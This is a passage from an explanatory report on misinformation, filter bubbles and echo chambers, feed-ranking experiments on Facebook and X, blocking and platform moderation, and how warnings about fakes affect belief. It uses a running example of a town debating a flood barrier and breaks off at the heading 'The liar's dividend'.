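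A larger supply of misinformation can also matter on topics that had little of it before. National politics already attracts more false stories than anyone could read, but there may be none about a small town's flood barrier. A few AI-written articles about the barrier could then be most of what residents find when they search for news about it.

In a crisis, even a few false messages can do harm. Vosoughi and colleagues mention a false tweet about an explosion injuring Barack Obama that wiped out $130 billion in stock value. Hackers had posted it from the Associated Press's account in 2013, and prices recovered within minutes. Investors trusted the source and had no time to check, so the tweet could move the market without AI or a large number of posts.

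AI makes it easier to post detailed, plausible false reports before many accurate ones have appeared. For example, in the first half hour of a flood, residents might post five accurate reports while ten fabricated ones appear. If there were 500 accurate reports by morning, the fabricated ones would make up only about 2% of the total. A study of the whole night would find very little misinformation, even though two-thirds of the reports a driver could see in the first half hour were false.

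## Do filter bubbles change what people believe?

In the first half hour of a flood, what a driver sees depends mainly on what people have posted, but by morning there are more posts than anyone can read, and the feed picks which ones the driver sees. Some experiments have found that feeds can shift opinions a little. Measurements of people's feeds don't support the strongest version of the common fear that feeds pick whatever suits each reader, so that the two sides of the town's argument about a flood barrier never hear each other.

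### Bubbles and echo chambers

Eli Pariser introduced the term "filter bubble" in a 2011 book to describe the narrowed view of the world that people get when algorithms choose what each of them sees. Suppose two residents search for "flood barrier". Because of what each has clicked on before, the search engine shows one mostly articles about cost and the other mostly articles about safety. Each is in a filter bubble, and neither can tell what the other saw.

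The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen treats filter bubbles as one kind of epistemic bubble in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*. An epistemic bubble is a network that leaves out relevant views for whatever reason, and it can form without an algorithm. Nguyen imagines someone whose friends are all professors of aesthetics. This person would hear about every new opera but might miss developments in rap, or their own country's slide into fascism, even if every friend were honest and well informed.

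Members of an echo chamber hear other views but have learned to distrust the people who hold them. Nguyen's example is Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory about a child trafficking ring in a Washington restaurant. A believer entered the restaurant with a rifle, found no captive children and gave himself up. Members of his online forum heard what he had found but decided he was a paid actor.

New information can weaken a belief formed in a filter bubble. Suppose a resident has heard only that the proposed barrier would fail, and is 80% sure that it would. The resident then reads an engineers' report that says it would hold. If such a report is four times as likely when a barrier is sound as when it isn't, the resident's confidence that the barrier would fail should drop to 50%.

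The same report may not change anyone's mind in an echo chamber. Suppose a campaign leader has told followers that the council pays its engineers to approve everything. A follower who believes this expects a favourable report whether or not the barrier is sound, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the follower remains 80% sure that the barrier would fail. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this evidential preemption.

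The report can even strengthen the echo chamber, because the leader predicted it. If a follower is 70% sure that the leader is reliable, and thinks the report was certain to appear if the leader is reliable but only 60% likely if not, the follower's trust should rise to about 80%. But the 60% estimate is too low, because honest engineers who found the barrier sound would almost certainly have approved it too. The successful prediction is therefore hardly any evidence that the leader is reliable.

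Distrusting outsiders is sometimes justified. Nguyen points out that an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have been right to distrust most people. Echo chambers go wrong because members distrust people for being outsiders, however reliable those people are.

### How a feed narrows what people see

Platforms rank posts largely by how likely each user seems to click, like, comment or share, as Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. This can create a feedback loop. Suppose a feed begins with equal numbers of posts for and against the barrier, and a resident clicks on 12% of those against it and 8% of those for it. If the feed divides each week's posts in proportion to the previous week's clicks, posts against the barrier make up 60% of the feed in the second week, 69% in the third and 84% in the fifth, even though the resident's tastes haven't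 changed. If the feed divided posts in proportion to the click rate for each kind instead, the share would stay at 60%.

Users also narrow their own feeds by choosing whom to follow and whom to block. Algorithms can influence these choices by introducing a user to an account, whose posts keep appearing once the user follows it. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) tested part of this process in a controlled experiment. Personalised rankings that rewarded engagement made audiences more polarised and led people to more extreme content.

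However, ranking by engagement doesn't necessarily hide the other side. Stray and colleagues cite research showing that posts hostile to political opponents attract more engagement. An opponent of the barrier might therefore see many posts about its supporters, mostly by people who strongly dislike them.

### How varied people's feeds are

The best measurements of exposure come from *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), which covers all active adult Facebook users in the United States in the summer of 2020. Facebook's software estimated each user's politics on a scale from left to right, and the researchers scored Pages and groups by the average politics of their audiences. They then calculated how much of each user's feed came from friends, Pages and groups on the same side.

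| Share of a user's feed from like-minded sources | Share of users |
|---|---|
| More than 75% | 20.6% |
| 50% to 75% | 30.6% |
| 25% to 50% | 25.6% |
| Less than 25% | 23.1% |

The median user got 50.4% of their feed from like-minded sources, 14.7% from sources on the other side, and the rest from politically mixed sources. Most people were therefore not isolated, but only about a third got a quarter or more of their feed from the other side.

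These figures are based on each source's political leaning, not on what it posted, so a cousin's wedding photographs count as like-minded content if the cousin votes the same way as the user. Political content made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw, and 29% of users got more than three-quarters of their political content from like-minded sources.

Audiences for political news were more politically divided. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarizes research on 208 million Facebook users and reports a segregation score of about 0.35 for news sites, meaning that the sites a typical conservative saw had audiences about 35 percentage points more conservative than the sites a typical liberal saw. Pages and groups divided people more than friends did, perhaps because people choose friends for many reasons besides politics.

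The algorithm doesn't seem to have caused most of the imbalance. Iyer reports an experiment in which researchers gave some Facebook users a feed with the newest posts first. Like-minded posts made up 48.1% of that feed, compared with 53.7% of the ordinary feed, and posts from the other side made up 18.7%, compared with 20.7%. In both feeds, users saw about 2.6 like-minded posts for every post from the other side. The ratio seems to have come mainly from who people were connected to, although Facebook's earlier recommendations may have influenced those connections.

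Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that Democrats saw a larger share of conservative posts in their algorithmic feeds than in their chronological ones (9.3% of political content versus 5.4%). They also cite several studies of Google and YouTube that found little evidence of filter bubbles.

Nguyen objects that such measurements can only be evidence against filter bubbles, not echo chambers. A resident who reads the engineers' report and dismisses it as propaganda has a varied feed but may still be in an echo chamber. To find echo chambers, researchers would have to measure whom people trust and why.

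### Changing the feed on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US election, academics and Meta researchers ran three experiments that changed volunteers' feeds for three months. In the first, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, showed Facebook and Instagram users the newest posts at the top. The second was the same team's reshare experiment, described earlier. In the third, Nyhan and colleagues moved posts from like-minded sources lower in Facebook users' feeds. The table includes figures from the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023).

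| Change to the feed | What Facebook users saw | What happened to attitudes and knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | 69% more from untrustworthy sources and 43% fewer uncivil posts | No significant change in polarisation or political knowledge |
| No reshared posts | Less than half as much political news and 31% less from untrustworthy sources | No significant change in polarisation, but less knowledge of the news |
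| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | Like-minded share of 36.2% instead of 53.7% | No measurable change in eight political attitudes |

The third experiment, with 23,377 participants, is the most direct test of whether bubbles polarise people. The comparison group, whose feeds were left as usual, saw about 143 posts a day from like-minded sources, while the group with altered feeds saw about 92. Many of the replacement posts were politically mixed, but the share of posts from the other side also rose, from 20.7% to 27.9%. People with altered feeds became more likely to engage with each like-minded post they still saw and less likely to engage with each post from the other side.

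Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on any of the eight attitudes, which included hostility between parties and belief in false claims. If people's answers on a 100-point scale typically differ from the average by 25 points, an effect of that size would be 3 points. The experiment is strong evidence that making a feed more varied for three months doesn't change people's politics much. It is weaker evidence about how Facebook had already affected them, since most participants had presumably used it for years.

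Meta's involvement is another reason for caution. Michael Wagner, the project's outside observer, thought that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. However, the company could not block publication, and Iyer quotes Wagner as calling the studies rigorous.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues studied X without the company's cooperation. In the summer of 2023 they recruited 4,965 active US users, 76% of whom already used the algorithmic "For you" feed. The rest used the chronological "Following" feed, which shows only posts from accounts they follow. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks.

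Some people therefore switched the algorithm on, some switched it off, and others kept the feed they had. The table compares each group that switched with the people who began on the same feed and kept it. The changes are in percentage points.

| | Switched the algorithm on | Switched the algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Priority for issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
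| Belief that the criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Following at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

None of the changes in the last column is statistically significant. Neither switch had a detectable effect on which party people supported or how they felt about the two parties. The changes in opinion came mainly from Republicans and independents.

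The algorithm favoured posts that had already attracted attention. Posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Conservative posts also appeared more often in the algorithmic feed. The share of posts from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, while the share from news organisations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%.

Gauthier and colleagues think that switching the algorithm off had no effect because people kept following the accounts it had led them to. For example, a resident might follow a campaigner against the barrier after seeing their posts in the algorithmic feed, and keep seeing their posts after returning to the chronological feed. The data support this explanation, because after the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than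 the feeds of those who had never switched.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Nobody switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the claim that its effects last depends on comparing different people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated on average. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but people who pick their own settings may also differ in personality and so react differently to what they see.

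### Reranking posts and showing opposing views

Other researchers have changed feeds based on the content of posts. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 users of X before the 2024 US election and had them install a browser extension. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or contempt for democratic rules, and the extension moved them up or down in people's feeds for a week. These posts made up about a tenth of the feeds.

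Participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. People who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 points warmer than a comparison group, and people who saw more were 2.5 points colder. Judging by long-term trends in the United States, each change is about as large as three years of rising hostility. About three-quarters of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience, so it's unlikely that many were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

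Stray and colleagues ran a longer test, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. They compared ordinary feeds with five alternatives, including some that promoted constructive posts or added news from reliable sources across the political spectrum. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party by 1.5 points. The browser extension that changed the feeds worked only on desktop computers, so changing the feeds on people's phones too might have had a larger effect.

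Showing people opposing views has had mixed results. Stray and colleagues describe an experiment by Ro'ee Levy in which people who subscribed to news outlets from the other side became slightly less hostile, by about one point. But Larooij and Törnberg cite a 2018 study by Christopher Bail and others, which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. One possible reason, based on Nguyen's distinction, is that the same article could inform someone in a bubble and annoy someone in an echo chamber. The results don't show this, because people can also react badly to an opposing view that is rude or badly argued.

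### Why the results differ

A week of reranking on X changed people's feelings, while three months of changes on Facebook did not, so the length of the experiments can't be the main reason some found effects and others didn't.

The platform may matter more. About half the posts in the X feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected were political, compared with 7% of what the median Facebook user saw. The two teams classified posts differently, but the gap is large enough that the same ranking change would probably affect far more political content on X. X's owner can also change what its algorithm promotes. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi says that an algorithm built to attract attention could favour other political views in other countries.

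Opinions may be especially hard to change in the last weeks of a bitter presidential campaign. Meta also made dozens of emergency changes to Facebook's feed during the 2020 experiments, so the comparison groups did not have the usual feed.

The experiments also changed different things. Nyhan and colleagues showed users fewer posts from people on their own side, regardless of content, which cut uncivil content only from 3.15% of the feed to 2.81%. Piccardi and colleagues removed about 90% of the hostile posts from some feeds. If hostility is what turns people against the other party, removing hostile posts should have a much larger effect.

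Finally, the Facebook and Instagram experiments removed an influence that people had already experienced, as did switching off the algorithm on X. Both had little effect on attitudes. An experiment with new users would better test how a feed affects people. Leaving a platform altogether removes the influence of the whole platform, including the accounts people follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite a study in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised.

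### A simulated network

Researchers can simulate building a social network from scratch, which they can't do with real people. For *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) created 500 AI users whose ages, politics and interests were based on a survey of American voters. They used a language model to determine what each user posted and reposted, and which accounts it followed. Every feed had five posts from accounts the user followed and five popular posts from other accounts.

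The users soon split along party lines. About 92% of follows were between users in the same political group, and the top tenth of users had at least three-quarters of all followers. More partisan users attracted slightly more followers and reposts.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these patterns can arise without a complex recommendation algorithm, though their basic model includes a simple one that promotes popular posts. A version that showed the newest posts instead is better evidence for their conclusion. Attention was much more evenly shared, and the largest following fell from an average of 203 users to 56, but the political groups remained just as separate. Showing users more posts from the other party also made little difference. The most successful of the six changes, which promoted empathetic and well-reasoned posts, reduced the share of follows within groups only to about 87%.

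The simulation shows that people's choices about whom to follow could be enough to divide a network, but it is not evidence about how people behave. A language model told that a user is a Republican may make that user more predictably partisan than a real Republican would be, and Larooij and Törnberg warn that such biases are hard to detect. The result fits the Facebook data, where the balance between the two sides hardly depended on the ranking.

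Simulations are more useful when researchers can check them. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) simulated 13,835 users and compared one result, the effect of adding news to feeds, with a study of real people. The effects were in the same direction and similar in size relative to the amount of news added. This supports using such simulations to choose which changes to test on people, but it is little evidence that they can predict how a whole network will develop.

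### Opinions, knowledge and impressions of others

The experiments' strongest evidence is for small changes in opinions about current issues and in feelings towards the other party. Loyalty to a party seems much harder to change. Roland Hodler and his fellow researchers on the X study suggest in the University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) that party loyalty may take far longer than a few weeks to shift.

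There is less evidence that feeds change what people know. Removing reshares made people less informed about the news, probably because it removed so much news from their feeds. But the chronological feed had no detectable effect on political knowledge, and Stray and colleagues found no improvement even when they added reliable news until it made up as much as 15% of people's feeds. Many people may already learn the main news elsewhere, or scroll past the news in their feeds.

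Feeds could have a larger effect on people's impressions of what others think. In the comparison group of Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, 72% of the posts from sources with a clear political leaning came from the user's own side. If posts about the barrier followed the same pattern in an evenly divided town, supporters and opponents would each agree with 72% of the posts they saw. Both groups could conclude that they were in the majority, even though all the posts were genuine and each group saw posts from the other side.

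Agreement in a feed like this is weak evidence of what the town thinks, because it partly reflects how the reader's network formed. Nguyen compares relying on it to the mistake of someone who chooses friends because those friends believe in the Paleo diet, then becomes more confident in the diet because the friends all agree.

It is less clear that readers are misled. Removing reshares did not detectably change how polarised people thought the country was, and the alternative feeds that Stray and colleagues tested did not change people's estimates of how many others supported political violence. Neither experiment measured readers' more basic beliefs about how many people share their own opinions.

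## What does blocking do to the evidence a person sees?

People can also change their feeds by blocking other users or choosing to see less of them. In *The Interpersonal is Political*, the philosopher Alexis Elder cites a 2016 study in which 39% of social media users had done this because of politics. A resident who blocks opponents of the flood barrier will see less opposition than there is. How badly this misleads the resident depends partly on whether they know what is missing.

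### Ways to cut someone off

John (2024), in *A Classification of Features for Interpersonal Disconnectivity in Digital Media*, examined 37 online services and found 52 names for features that cut people off from one another. John sorted these features into six kinds, according to whose feed changes, whether each person stays connected to the other, and whether they can still see each other's profiles. The first six rows of the table show these kinds, and the last two cover decisions that somebody else makes for the user.

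| Action | Who decides | Whose view changes | Who can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | The user | Both people's, including profiles | The other person can usually work it out |
| Unfriend | The user | Both people's feeds | The other person may notice a missing friend |
| Unfollow | The user | The user's feed | The other person may notice a missing follower |
| Mute | The user | The user's feed | Only the user |
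| Withhold posts from someone | The user | The other person's feed | Only the user |
| Remove a follower | The user | The other person's feed | The other person may notice |
| Adopt a shared blocklist | Whoever maintains the list, once a user or moderator adopts it | Everyone the list covers | Users may know about the list but not who is on it |
| Remove a post or account | The platform | Everyone's | The author may notice, but readers often can't |

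A reader can therefore lose evidence through other people's choices. If a resident who supports the barrier hides her posts from a brother-in-law who opposes it, he will see less support than there is and can't know why. Instagram's "restrict" feature has a similar effect. A restricted user can still comment on a post, but the post's author and the author's followers don't see the comment, so the commenter may take the lack of replies to mean that nobody had an answer.

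### The arithmetic of selective removal

Suppose a user has 100 contacts who all post equally often, and 60 favour the barrier while 40 oppose it. If the user blocks 30 of the opponents, 60 of the remaining 70 contacts favour the barrier, so support appears to be 86%, although nobody has posted anything false. Blocking 30 contacts at random would typically have left the figure near 60%.

A user who remembers the blocks can add the 30 opponents back when estimating support, but a user who adopted a shared list that removed the same 30 people can't do this without knowing who they were. Knowing only the number removed doesn't help much, because true support is 60% if all 30 opposed the barrier and 90% if all 30 favoured it.

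A person who remembers blocking these 30 people can correct the count, but still can't see what they have posted since. Some may have changed their minds, and one may have posted a good argument or the first report of water near the school.

Blocking bots can make the sample more representative. Suppose the user's feed also contains 50 bots that all post against the barrier. Only 60 of the 150 accounts favour it, so support appears to be 40%. Blocking the bots restores the correct figure of 60%. But the user has to recognise bots by something other than their opinions. A user who assumes that the harshest critics are bots, and blocks 20 real opponents along with the 50 bots, will see 75% support.

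Choices about whom to connect with can mislead a whole group. The writer Richard Mason describes an online game by Nicky Case in which the player decides which of nine people know one another. Only a third of them drink heavily, but the player can arrange the connections so that all nine think half the group does. This works because the same few heavy drinkers can be friends with nearly everyone.

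### Whom people block

*Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* (Martel, Mosleh and colleagues, 2024) reports two field experiments on how politics affects blocking. The researchers set up human-looking accounts that supported the Democrats or the Republicans and shared news from outlets on that side. They then had the accounts follow politically active users and recorded who blocked them.

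In the first experiment, in December 2020, users were about 12 times as likely to block an account from the other party as one from their own. In the second, in spring 2022, they were about four times as likely to block an account from the other party as a politically neutral one, and blocked accounts from their own party about as rarely as neutral ones.

These ratios are large partly because few users blocked either kind of account. In the first experiment, the difference was 5.7 percentage points, which implies that about 6% of users blocked an account from the other party and 0.5% blocked one from their own. In the second, the difference was 6.8 points. The accounts were also strangers to the users, so blocking one probably removed little that was already in a user's feed.

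Democrats were more likely than Republicans to single out the other party's accounts for blocking, especially in the first experiment. They may have been reacting to what the accounts posted, because the Republican accounts had shared less reliable and more toxic material. When Martel and colleagues showed people profiles without any posts, they found no significant difference between the parties. They also asked 96 people who had blocked an account for their main reason. The most common reason, given by 27%, was never wanting to see the account's posts. Only 5% mainly wanted to keep the account from seeing their own posts.

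Blocking unreliable accounts can make a feed more accurate but still give a false impression of what people think. Kaiser, Vaccari and Chadwick (2022), in *Partisan Blocking*, asked 968 social media users how they would respond to a friend who shared misinformation. Participants, particularly those on the left, were more willing to block or unfollow a friend whose politics differed from their own. Vaccari suggests in Nieman Lab (2022) that people on the left may have become used to blocking because right-wing voters tend to share more misinformation, but warns that biased blocking also removes other views.

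Biased blocking can also leave a user with misinformation that mostly suits their own side. Suppose ten friends on each side share false stories, and the user blocks six opponents but only two allies. The number of friends sharing false stories falls from 20 to 12, but eight of those 12 are now on the user's side.

People seldom cut off the accounts that mislead them. Ashkinaze, Gilbert and Budak tracked about 900,000 followers of some 5,000 Twitter accounts that spread health misinformation. Only 0.52% of these follows ended each month, and at that rate 94% would last a year. Users were 31% more likely to unfollow accounts that did not spread misinformation than accounts that did.

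### Blocking on Bluesky and Mastodon

Most platforms keep blocks private, but on the social network Bluesky they are public. *Who's Blocking Whom?* (Galbiati, Bono and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,071,079 blocks that 219,487 users made there between June and August 2024, an average of 14 each. Only about 5% of the blocks came within a week of a direct interaction between the two accounts, such as a reply or a like. The share rose to about 22% when it included pairs of accounts that had interacted with the same third account.

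Many people therefore seem to block accounts they have had no recent exchange with. They may still have read the account's posts, since reading doesn't count as an interaction in these data. The study was designed to predict blocks, and one useful predictor was how many other people had recently blocked an account. Galbiati and colleagues warn that a tool using this number to suggest whom to block could reinforce a group's exclusion of someone. Fifty people might then block the same resident because of one person's complaint, and a newcomer who saw 50 blocks would overestimate how many people had found their own reason to block the resident.

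In *Politics and Polarization on Bluesky*, Salloum, Iannucci and colleagues (2025) found that on Bluesky's most polarised topics, the smaller side made up 1% to 2% of users. If 15 people in a discussion of 1,000 disagree with the rest, blocking all of them raises visible agreement only from 98.5% to 100%. But it also hides the few dissenters, and Asch's experiments suggest that dissenters can make it easier for others to resist a majority.

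On Mastodon, moderators can make these decisions for whole communities. Mastodon consists of thousands of independently run servers whose users can talk to one another, and the moderators of one server can block another server entirely. If ten members of a 1,000-member server harass people, blocking that server also hides the other 990 members from everyone on the server that blocked it.

Many moderators rely on shared lists of servers to block. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media*, examined five of these lists and interviewed 12 moderators. The lists varied widely in their goals, their criteria for including a server and how openly their maintainers explained decisions. The moderators valued the lists as protection against abuse but worried about blocking servers by mistake. They suggested improvements such as filters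 by category, which could let a moderator block only the servers listed for spam.

Some servers publish a list of the servers they block, so a careful user can find out that something is missing. But the list doesn't show what people on the blocked servers think about, for example, a flood barrier.

### Whether cutting people off changes what they believe

Martel, Galbiati, Salloum and their colleagues measured networks and behaviour, and Kaiser and colleagues measured what people said they would do. None of them tested whether blocking changed anyone's beliefs. A few experiments have come closer to testing this by removing certain accounts or posts from people's feeds.

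In two experiments with 494 and 1,133 participants, Rathje and colleagues offered X users incentives to unfollow highly partisan influencers (*Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity*). Unfollowing improved feelings towards the other party by 23.5% compared with a control group, and the effect lasted at least six months. Participants also engaged with more accurate news and were more satisfied with their feeds.

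This is good evidence that unfollowing a few accounts can have lasting effects, but it doesn't show that blocking opponents would do the same. People can only unfollow accounts they follow, so many of the influencers were probably on the participants' own side. The main result is also about feelings towards the other party, and people can feel warmer towards opponents without learning how many there are or whether they are right.

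In *The Elite Effect*, Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues (2026) tested factual beliefs more directly. They gave X users in the United States a custom app that hid posts by politicians and other political elites. They report that this made people less susceptible to misinformation and less likely to share material from unreliable sources.

The design makes the result about beliefs less certain. According to the *Supplementary Materials for The Elite Effect*, about half the participants dropped out. The researchers recruited the control group in an earlier phase of the 2024 election campaign than the groups whose feeds they changed, so they had to match participants with similar characteristics. Matching can't rule out the effects of news that broke between the two phases.

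One of the belief tests also gave credit only for "definitely true" or "definitely false". Someone who moved from "probably false" to "definitely false" on a false claim would count as having improved, although they had only become more confident.

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about filtering that users can't see. In a study of 664 participants, a browser extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks and closed the gaps they left. Participants with filtered feeds were no more likely than the control group to report a change in their experience, so they had little chance of correcting for what was missing.

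Even so, the researchers found no evidence that filtering gave people a more benign view of society, such as by making discrimination seem less common. People did become lonelier, and their symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that people can learn from toxic posts what others around them are arguing about. Most of the hidden political posts with a clear affiliation came from the user's own side.

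None of these experiments randomly assigned people to block ordinary opponents and then measured how many others they thought shared their view. There is good reason to think blocking could give people the false impression of 86% support, but nobody has shown how often it does.

### Removal by a platform

When a platform removes posts, it changes the evidence for everyone. Harris argues that this can weaken the remaining evidence even if the removed posts were false. In his example, most specialists correctly say that a treatment for a new virus doesn't work, while a few insist that it does. Most readers can't assess the research themselves, so they rely on the specialists' agreement. If moderators remove the dissenters' posts, readers see complete agreement, but they would also see it if moderators removed dissent from a false claim.

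Harris thinks this makes some distrust of the remaining consensus rational. He cites interviews in which people said the suppression of dissent had made them suspicious of scientific agreement about COVID-19. The interviewees had already been labelled conspiracy theorists, so the interviews are weak evidence about the general public. But philosophers of science have also argued that a consensus is worth more when people are free to dissent from it.

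How much blocking weakens the evidence, if at all, depends on how reliable the moderators are. Suppose that, without moderation, nearly all specialists online would reject a treatment in 80% of cases where it doesn't work and 4% of cases where it does, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 20. Now suppose moderators always pick a side and remove everyone who disagrees. If they pick the right side 90% of the time, agreement that the treatment doesn't work has a ratio of only 9 (90% divided by 10%). If they are right 98% of the time, the ratio is 49, and the filtered consensus is better evidence than the unfiltered one.

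In both cases, the agreement shows only what the moderators believe. Readers can no longer tell whether 2% or 40% of specialists disagreed, which might matter to someone deciding whether to wait for more research.

Harris also argues that moderators can do damage without suppressing anything true, because a realistic possibility that they might do so can be enough. This follows from some theories of knowledge that require people to be able to rule out every relevant way of being wrong. The possibility is less worrying if we ask how much a reader's confidence should change. If there is only a one in ten chance that the less reliable moderators intervened, the likelihood ratio falls from 20 to about 18.

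### Fakes and harassment

Platforms also remove posts for being fake, and Harris accepts that this can restore information. If a platform deletes fabricated flood videos, the remaining videos become better evidence of a flood. Similarly, deleting 50 bots that oppose the barrier makes the remaining opposition a better guide to what residents think. Moderators can do this without deciding whether the barrier is a good idea, so it threatens honest dissent less. Readers still have to trust moderators to tell bots from people.

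Leaving everything up can distort the evidence too, because harassment silences people. Elder describes a survey in which over 80% of people were willing to discuss a political issue in person, but just over 40% were willing to online. Elder argues that being able to disconnect from hostile people can help people take part in discussions, including with those who disagree with them.

Suppose that of 100 residents, 60 support the barrier and 40 oppose it, but five abusive opponents have frightened 20 supporters into silence. Opinion looks evenly split, at 40 to 40. If moderators remove the five and the 20 start posting again, visible support is 60 out of 95, or 63%, which is much closer to the true 60%.

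We don't know how often removal brings people back like this. In an earlier experiment, described in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) hid toxic content from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. These users spent less time on the platforms, which counts against the idea that toxic posts generally drive onlookers away. But abuse may silence its targets rather than its audience, and targets may keep reading even when they no longer dare to post.

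Harris points out that if moderators don't control what people see, others will, and that bots and generative AI give those others more power to do so. He doesn't conclude that platforms should stop removing misinformation. A reader who distrusts a consensus because moderators may have removed dissenting posts has similar reason to distrust one if a bot operator may have added fake posts in support.

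## Does the possibility of fakes make people doubt what is true?

Readers who have heard about bots and deepfakes may start to doubt genuine reports as well as fake ones. Some doubt is sensible, but a resident who dismisses every flood video as AI will also dismiss videos of a real flood. Experiments have found that warnings about fakes can lower belief in accurate claims, and that politicians can gain support by calling true stories fake. It is harder to show that AI has reduced trust in the news, because that trust was falling long before AI could write news.

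### Discernment

Discernment is the difference between how much people believe true items and how much they believe false ones. Suppose people believe 70% of true items and 40% of false ones, so their discernment is 30 points. If a warning about fakes lowers those figures to 60% and 30%, discernment is still 30 points. The warning has made people harder to fool, but they also reject true items they would otherwise have believed.

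Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how many of the items people see are false. In the table, a mistake means believing a false item or rejecting a true one.

| False items out of 100 | Mistakes before the warning | Mistakes after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31 | 39 |
| 50 | 35 | 35 |
| 80 | 38 | 32 |

Most people's news is closest to the first row. In Grinberg and colleagues' study of the 2016 election, fake news sites supplied about 1% of the political links in an average feed. For these readers, doubting everything a little more leads to more mistakes.

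The two kinds of mistake can also do very different amounts of harm. Suppose a parent gets a call in their child's voice asking for £5,000. Even if only one such call in 100 is fake, it makes sense to hang up and ring the child back, because checking takes a minute and not checking loses an average of £50 a call. A driver who believes a false flood report may take an unnecessary detour, while one who rejects a true report may die. General doubt is therefore most reasonable where fakes are common, or where believing one would do serious harm and checking is quick. Tulin and colleagues similarly suggest that scepticism does less harm if it leads people to verify a claim.

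### Warnings and belief in true claims

*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested several common responses to misinformation in an experiment with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw two posts on an imitation Facebook page, then rated three true claims and two false ones from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate). The table shows how the Americans' ratings differed from those of a control group.

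| What the posts contained | Change for false claims | Change for true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checks stressing who made the claim | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| Fact-checks stressing the claim itself | −0.37 | Not significant |
| Tips for spotting misinformation | −0.14 | Not significant |
| Tips for spotting biased news | Not significant | −0.10 |
| News about misinformation | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| News about misinformation that also said it was rare | −0.27 | −0.13 |

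Ordinary news about misinformation lowered belief in true and false claims by about the same amount, much as in the invented example above. Only the two kinds of fact-check improved the Americans' discernment. In Poland, ordinary news about misinformation made discernment worse, and in Hong Kong nothing had a significant effect.

The American effects had disappeared a week later, so a single warning probably does little lasting harm or good. But people hear such warnings often. Hoes and colleagues found that the number of articles in major US newspapers mentioning fake news, misinformation or disinformation rose from 1,979 in 2010 to 9,012 in 2017. In a 2019 experiment, Emily Van Duyn and Jessica Collier found that people who had read public figures' tweets about fake news trusted the media less and were worse at identifying real news.

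Warnings about AI may have a similar effect. In November 2023, Tulin and colleagues showed some of their 897 Canadian participants a two-minute video about how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make political disinformation. All participants then judged four genuine news items and four that AI had made up. The video raised the odds that a participant would call an item fake by 16%, which would turn a 50% chance into about 54%. The increase applied to both genuine and false items, and participants became no better at telling them apart. The effect is small, and it is somewhat uncertain because a separate analysis of each person's overall tendency to say "fake" found no significant difference between the groups.

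A warning can also make people more doubtful in general without protecting them from a particular misleading text. Spearing and colleagues had some participants read a passage about why AI text can be wrong. The passage lowered their trust in AI-generated information but didn't significantly reduce the influence of the misleading AI-written article they read next.

The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025), is more optimistic. It cites a meta-analysis in which teaching people about misinformation in advance improved discernment overall. It also suggests that some of the added scepticism may result from how researchers design their studies, for example if they show people more false items than true ones. That imbalance doesn't explain the results above, because Hoes and colleagues used more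 true claims than false ones, and Tulin and colleagues used equal numbers.

### The liar's dividend

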